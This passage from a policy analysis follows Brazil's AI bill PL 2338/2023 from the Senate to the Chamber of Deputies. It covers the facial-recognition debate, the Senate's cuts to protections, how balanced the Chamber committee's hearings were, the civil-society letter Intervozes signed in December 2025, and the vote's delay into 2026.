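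According to *A aplicação da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial na segurança pública brasileira*, by Freitas, Sousa and Nora, supporters present the technology as a way to protect citizens, prevent crime and locate wanted people. The Rio police's own figure is fairly good evidence for them, since it implies that about nine in ten stops were correct, a great improvement on the Maracanã operation. Facial recognition has also helped to identify suspects after the event, including people who stormed federal buildings in Brasília in January 2023, as Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* notes. The ban that Intervozes backed would also rule out using it in such investigations.

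Many deputies seem to accept the police case. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the AI bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, called the Senate text "too restrictive" in late 2025. A separate bill, PL 1828/23, would regulate the cameras directly. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026), the version on the agenda in July 2026 allowed facial recognition in stations, train carriages, streets and public buildings, but forbade mass surveillance. Scanning whole streets seems to be mass surveillance, unless the law defines the term very narrowly. The Chamber has since sent PL 1828/23 to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026).

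The campaign replies that the results do not justify the harm or the expense. Bahia's 903 alerts in 2019 led to warrants for fewer than 34 people. The state has spent about R$600 million on its system, an amount that O Panóptico, CESeC's monitoring project, compared with the price of 1,500 ambulances. The Bahia result is poor but old, and the campaign has no comparable answer to the newer figure from Rio. However, the Rio figure does not show how many fugitives the police caught only because of the cameras, so neither side can say what the technology adds to ordinary police work.

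### What would justify regulated use, or a ban

To justify regulated use, the police would need to publish the number of faces scanned, alerts, stops, arrests and mistakes for each deployment, with the mistakes broken down by race. Independent researchers could then compare the results with data from similar places without the cameras. If the cameras led to more arrests for serious violence, and wrongful stops were rare and no more common among Black people, Congress could defend narrow exceptions. Each use would still need a judge's approval, a fixed area and an end date.

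The case for a ban would be much stronger if the racial gap persisted despite stricter settings and human checks, or if the cameras mostly found people the police would have caught anyway. Evidence that the authorities used the cameras against political opponents would also strengthen it considerably. Such misuse is plausible in Brazil, where the Supreme Court ruled against the Ministry of Justice over a dossier on "antifascists" compiled in a secret operation that targeted teachers and police officers.

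Given the present evidence, suspending live facial recognition until the police publish such data is easier to defend than the Senate's broad exceptions or a permanent ban. Intervozes and the other signatories of the 2022 letter expressly rejected a moratorium. They considered mass surveillance itself a violation of rights, so they would find even an error-free system with proven benefits unacceptable.

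## Keeping the protections in the bill, from the Senate to the Chamber

In the two weeks before they passed the bill, senators cut several of its protections. The coalition still supported the weakened bill, and has since tried to stop the Chamber of Deputies from cutting more protections. Intervozes joined that effort in its own name in December 2025 by signing an open letter to the deputies.

### From the July draft to the December votes

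By 4 July 2024, Eduardo Gomes had produced a draft that Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted Congress to pass. On 8 July the coalition published an open letter, "Defending Brazilian AI legislation that protects rights". *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos*, a coalition leaflet from later that year, refers readers to this letter for the argument that Brazil urgently needed AI rules based on human rights. The leaflet lists what the July draft offered, including a risk assessment before any system reached the market, rules to limit mass job losses, and payment for artists whose work trains AI. Its one explicit objection was that the draft did not ban facial recognition in public security and criminal justice. The letter and the leaflet are coalition texts, so they are only indirect evidence of Intervozes' own view.

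The Senate committee had planned to vote in July, but its chair, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote. Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting the bill, but did not report Viana's reasons.

Some groups also complained about access to the committee. Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) quotes a complaint that the committee announced a hearing only in the week it took place and did not explain how it chose the speakers. In a Senado Federal transcript, one speaker rejects this kind of criticism, citing the very large number of hearings and saying that anyone who claimed access was difficult would struggle to prove it. However, the number of hearings does not show whether people had enough notice to prepare for them.

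Gomes read a new text to the committee on 28 November. The next day the coalition published a statement, warning in its title of setbacks and threats but also mentioning guarantees of rights. On 3 December Data Privacy Brasil, a member of the coalition, supported the text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), despite what it called setbacks for workers.

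After the government and opposition reached a deal, the committee approved the bill on 5 December by symbolic vote, in which members do not register individual votes. The full Senate passed it five days later, with a group of singers and actors present to support its copyright rules.

### The protections that changed

Five parts of the bill were in dispute during these months.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Who wanted it changed | Senate text | Response from the coalition or its members |
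|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker protections | Measures against mass dismissals; human review of automated decisions about workers | CNI, according to critics | Most of them gone | Criticised the loss but backed the bill |
| Information integrity | A ground for classing systems as high-risk, and part of a duty on developers | The opposition in the Senate | A general principle only | Called it a dilution, perhaps with little effect |
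| Recommendation systems | High-risk | Platforms and the political right, according to critics | Not on the high-risk list | Asked the Chamber to restore the rule |
| Copyright | Consent and payment for works used in training | Industry groups, according to critics | Kept, with exceptions | Supported it |
| Simplified regimes | Fewer cases | Senators and some ministries, according to critics | Extended to innovation and public-interest projects | Warned of gaps in the law |

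Gomes cut the worker protections in the text of 28 November. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, writing in Brasil de Fato for DiraCom, reported that the article on workers had lost most of its rules. Reports of the later votes do not suggest that senators restored them. A worker can still ask for human review under article 6 if the employer's system is high-risk, but that right does not address mass dismissals.

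The deal of 5 December concerned information integrity, which the bill links to the supply of reliable, diverse and accurate information. Gomes removed information integrity from the grounds for adding high-risk uses and also deleted article 31. According to Brasil de Fato, this article would have required developers to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before putting a system on the market. The duty also covered risks to fundamental rights and the environment, so the deletion affected much more than disinformation.

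Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, said he had been worried about freedom of expression. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, called the deleted passage rather confusing and said the principle had survived. André Fernandes, director of IP.rec, a research institute in the coalition, thought the cut weakened the text but might not matter in the end, since the principle remained. This seems too hopeful, because although a judge can use a principle to interpret other rules, it does not require developers to do anything before launch.

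The Senate appears to have cut the rule on recommendation systems in the final days, since Data Privacy Brasil was still defending it on 3 December. The rule covered systems that internet platforms use to hold people's attention. Two months later, Intervozes and eight other organisations told the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that this practice was a central problem with platforms. Of the Senate's cuts, the removal of this rule is probably the closest to Intervozes' own work.

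In March 2026 CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil-society representatives that helps steer Brazilian internet policy, pointed out that article 77 leaves content moderation to a separate law. The SIA, the regulatory system the bill would create, therefore could not add moderation systems to the high-risk list, and a platform could argue that the same exclusion covers its recommendation systems. CGI.br wants the deputies to delete the article.

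The Senate gave the coalition most of what it wanted on copyright. In 2022 the coalition had defended a broad exception for AI training, but by 2024 it counted consent and payment among the draft's merits. Paula Guedes, of the coalition's AI working group, said on the day of the floor vote that many digital artists were losing their jobs because of AI.

The two positions are closer than they look. The Senate text allows the use of protected works for research, journalism and education if the source is legitimate and the use is non-commercial and does not harm the authors' rights. This exception would probably cover the parasite research that the coalition cited in 2022.

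Valente and Martins saw the wider simplified regimes as a loophole. CGI.br otherwise agrees with them about the bill, supporting the open high-risk list and wanting a mandatory preliminary assessment, but it cites the simplified regimes as evidence that the bill is proportionate.

Companies' opposition to these rules is much better documented than the effect of their lobbying. News reports document the resistance of CNI, Google and Meta, and the opposition's request for the cuts on information integrity. Valente and Martins blamed lobbying, along with resistance from the right and far right, for the committee's earlier failure to vote. They also wrote that the federal government had begun to push for a weaker text once its economic ministries joined the talks. They thought business interests were "possibly" behind this shift, but cited no document or named source for it. Data Privacy Brasil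 also accused powerful industries of trying to dilute the text, but did not say which company had proposed which change to which senator.

### Why the coalition backed a weakened text

Guedes said in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) that the coalition considered the law urgent because companies and public bodies were already using AI in Brazil. In the coalition's view, the text secured the minimum for safe use, and the Chamber could deal with further amendments. Fernandes likewise described the cuts of 5 December as necessary to get the text passed.

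The rules of Congress provide another reason, though neither of them mentioned it. The Senate has the final say on the Chamber's changes, so senators could later defend the text they passed in December 2024 as a minimum. That text includes the list of rights, the open high-risk list and the copyright chapter. The worker protections and the rule on recommendation systems that were removed can return only if the deputies restore them and the senators accept.

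Supporting the bill was therefore reasonable, even for an organisation that disliked many of the cuts. The plan's weak point was the hope that the Chamber would improve the text.

### The Chamber's special committee

The Chamber installed a special committee on the bill on 20 May 2025, with 33 full members and 33 alternates. Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur and Luísa Canziani became chair. Canziani had been rapporteur for the AI bill that the Chamber passed in 2021, which the coalition had objected to.

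In an interview with Congresso em Foco (2025) before the committee's first meeting, Canziani promised a serious and balanced debate that would include programmers, startups, industry and civil society. She wanted to reconsider how the bill manages risk and whether it should cover copyright, because small developers might not be able to afford to comply. She also said that existing laws could cover liability, and ruled out using the AI bill to regulate platforms. Although she promised to include civil society, her comments gave the coalition little reason to expect a stronger text.

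The committee's work plan, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), similarly promised balanced panels with multiple points of view. It scheduled hearings from June to September, seminars until November, delivery of Ribeiro's report by 25 November, and a debate and vote on the report by the end of December. It listed civil society among the groups to invite to nine of the ten planned hearings.

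Data Privacy Brasil later compared the hearings with this promise. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) covers the 11 hearings with outside speakers, held from 10 June to 30 September. The table gives its percentages and a count of the speakers it lists for each hearing.

| Sector | Published share | Speakers listed |
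|---|---|---|
| Private sector | 33.1% | 24 |
| Government | 27.7% | 21 |
| Civil society | 21.6% | 14 |
| Technical and scientific community | 15% | 12 |

The first three percentages are averages of the shares at each hearing. The same method gives 17.6% for the technical and scientific community, which would also bring the total to 100%. The correction does not change the order of the sectors.

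Civil society had no speaker at four of the 11 hearings: one on competitiveness, two on infrastructure and one on AI in public services. The committee had promised in its plan to invite civil society for the topics of competitiveness and infrastructure.

The figure of 21.6% overstates how often the committee heard people who defend the users of AI systems. Six of the 14 civil-society speakers appeared at the two copyright hearings, among them representatives of record companies and book publishers. At the other nine hearings, only 8 of the 61 speakers came from civil society. One of those eight represented Conexis Brasil, a telecommunications industry association that Rodrigues and colleagues class as private elsewhere in the same study. They acknowledge that the line between the two sectors is contested.

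Guedes spoke on 17 June for ARTIGO 19, and Bruno Bioni spoke for Data Privacy Brasil a week earlier. No one spoke for Intervozes.

Several proposals from the hearings would weaken protections the coalition wants to keep. Some speakers proposed treating AI in public services as high-risk only when it is highly autonomous. The high-risk duties might then not apply to a system that recommends refusing someone a benefit if an official has to confirm the refusal. Business representatives suggested a "safe harbour", under which regulators would presume that a company complies with the law if it follows international technical standards. Technology companies proposed replacing prior licences for training data with an electronic opt-out for rights holders.

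The committee published videos, transcripts, summaries and the speakers' presentations, and Rodrigues and colleagues praised this openness as a significant advance for Brazilian democracy. But the deputies chose who took part in the debate, and the researchers also concluded that the private sector had predominated, at the expense of academia and civil society.

From 10 October the committee moved on to regional seminars, which Canziani said would explore successful uses of AI. Carneiro and Fernandes's *Informação Técnica* summarised one held in Fortaleza on 24 November, the day before Ribeiro's report was due.

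### The letter of 10 December 2025

Exactly a year after the Senate vote, 49 organisations wrote to the deputies. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) gives the text in English and lists Intervozes among the signatories. The letter is the best evidence of what Intervozes wants from PL 2338/2023, because it concerns this bill and Intervozes signed it.

The signatories made three requests:

- that Ribeiro release the text of his report;
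- that civil society have time to study any changes to the Senate's version;
- that every sector invited to the debate have an equal, or at least balanced, number of representatives.

The first two requests were urgent because Ribeiro's report was 15 days late and the work plan still called for a vote that month. If the committee had voted within days of the report's publication, organisations outside Congress would have had almost no chance to find a deleted protection in a long technical bill. CGI.br also asked the Chamber for adequate time between the rapporteur's text and the final vote.

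The request for balance came late, after the last hearing in September. The signatories also gave a fairly weak example when they complained that the hearing of 10 June had included only one woman, one member of a civil-society organisation and no Black or Indigenous people. Rodrigues and colleagues count two civil-society speakers that day, a third of the panel, because they include the Brazilian Computer Society. The four hearings without any civil-society speaker would have been better examples. But the complaint about race and gender does not depend on whether the Computer Society counts as civil society, and it matters for a law about systems that have led police to detain Black people by mistake.

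The letter also sets out what the signatories want the law to contain. They asked for:

- risk assessment, and measures to reduce harm;
- independent audits of algorithms, with civil society taking part;
- accessible ways to contest automated decisions and obtain human review;
- rules that let people identify synthetic content and hold those responsible to account;
- fair payment for copyright holders, information about which works AI companies use, and control for creators.

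Intervozes has therefore endorsed by name the main rights its coalition defends, along with the newer position on copyright. The letter does not settle more detailed disputes, such as whether the right to human review should cover systems that are not high-risk.

On policing, the letter is milder than earlier texts that Intervozes signed. It asks for "specific rules" for AI in criminal investigations, prisons and the enforcement of sentences, but does not repeat the demand for a ban on facial recognition. This does not necessarily mean that Intervozes has changed its mind, since the signatories ranged from the coalition and several of its members to screenwriters, dubbing artists, street vendors and an association of digital businesses, and some of them might not have signed a letter that demanded a ban.

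Some of the evidence in the letter is weak. The signatories wrote that AI-assisted fraud had risen by more than 300% between 2022 and 2024, citing only unnamed cybersecurity reports. They also cited error rates above 90% in facial recognition, a figure that mixes different measures. Neither claim is necessary for their procedural argument that people should be able to read a bill before the vote.

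The coalition thanked the Chamber for a "qualified debate" and offered to help the committee finish quickly. It wanted a law soon but was equally afraid of a hurried vote on an unseen text.

### The vote moves past the elections

The committee missed its deadline, which gave the organisations more time than they had asked for. On 9 June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, according to Lins and Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). He also cited a blocked voting agenda and the need to talk to the Senate. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August and, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende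 protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), kept working on his legislative priorities during the election campaign.

The bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other bills attached to it. News searches up to 5 December 2026 found no vote and no published report by Ribeiro.

Two other bills are easy to confuse with PL 2338/2023. The first is PL 6.237/2025, on AI governance, which is apparently the bill that Jornal Empresas & Negócios described in May 2026 as a companion proposal from the executive to create the SIA. The Senate's version of PL 2338/2023 already creates the SIA, so Congress will have to reconcile the two. If Congress moved the SIA into the executive's bill and then passed only PL 2338/2023, Brazilians would have new rights without the system meant to enforce them.

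The second is PL 4675/25, on competition in digital markets. The Chamber passed it on 3 December 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The bill sets up a unit in the competition authority, Cade, that can investigate large digital companies and propose special obligations for them. It addresses the concentration of economic power that Intervozes has long criticised, but does not replace the AI bill's rules on risk or the rights of affected people.

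The delay has kept the Senate's protections from being weakened further, but none of them is in force. If the vote is delayed past February 2027, when a new Chamber takes office, the coalition will have to make its case again to deputies who never attended the hearings.
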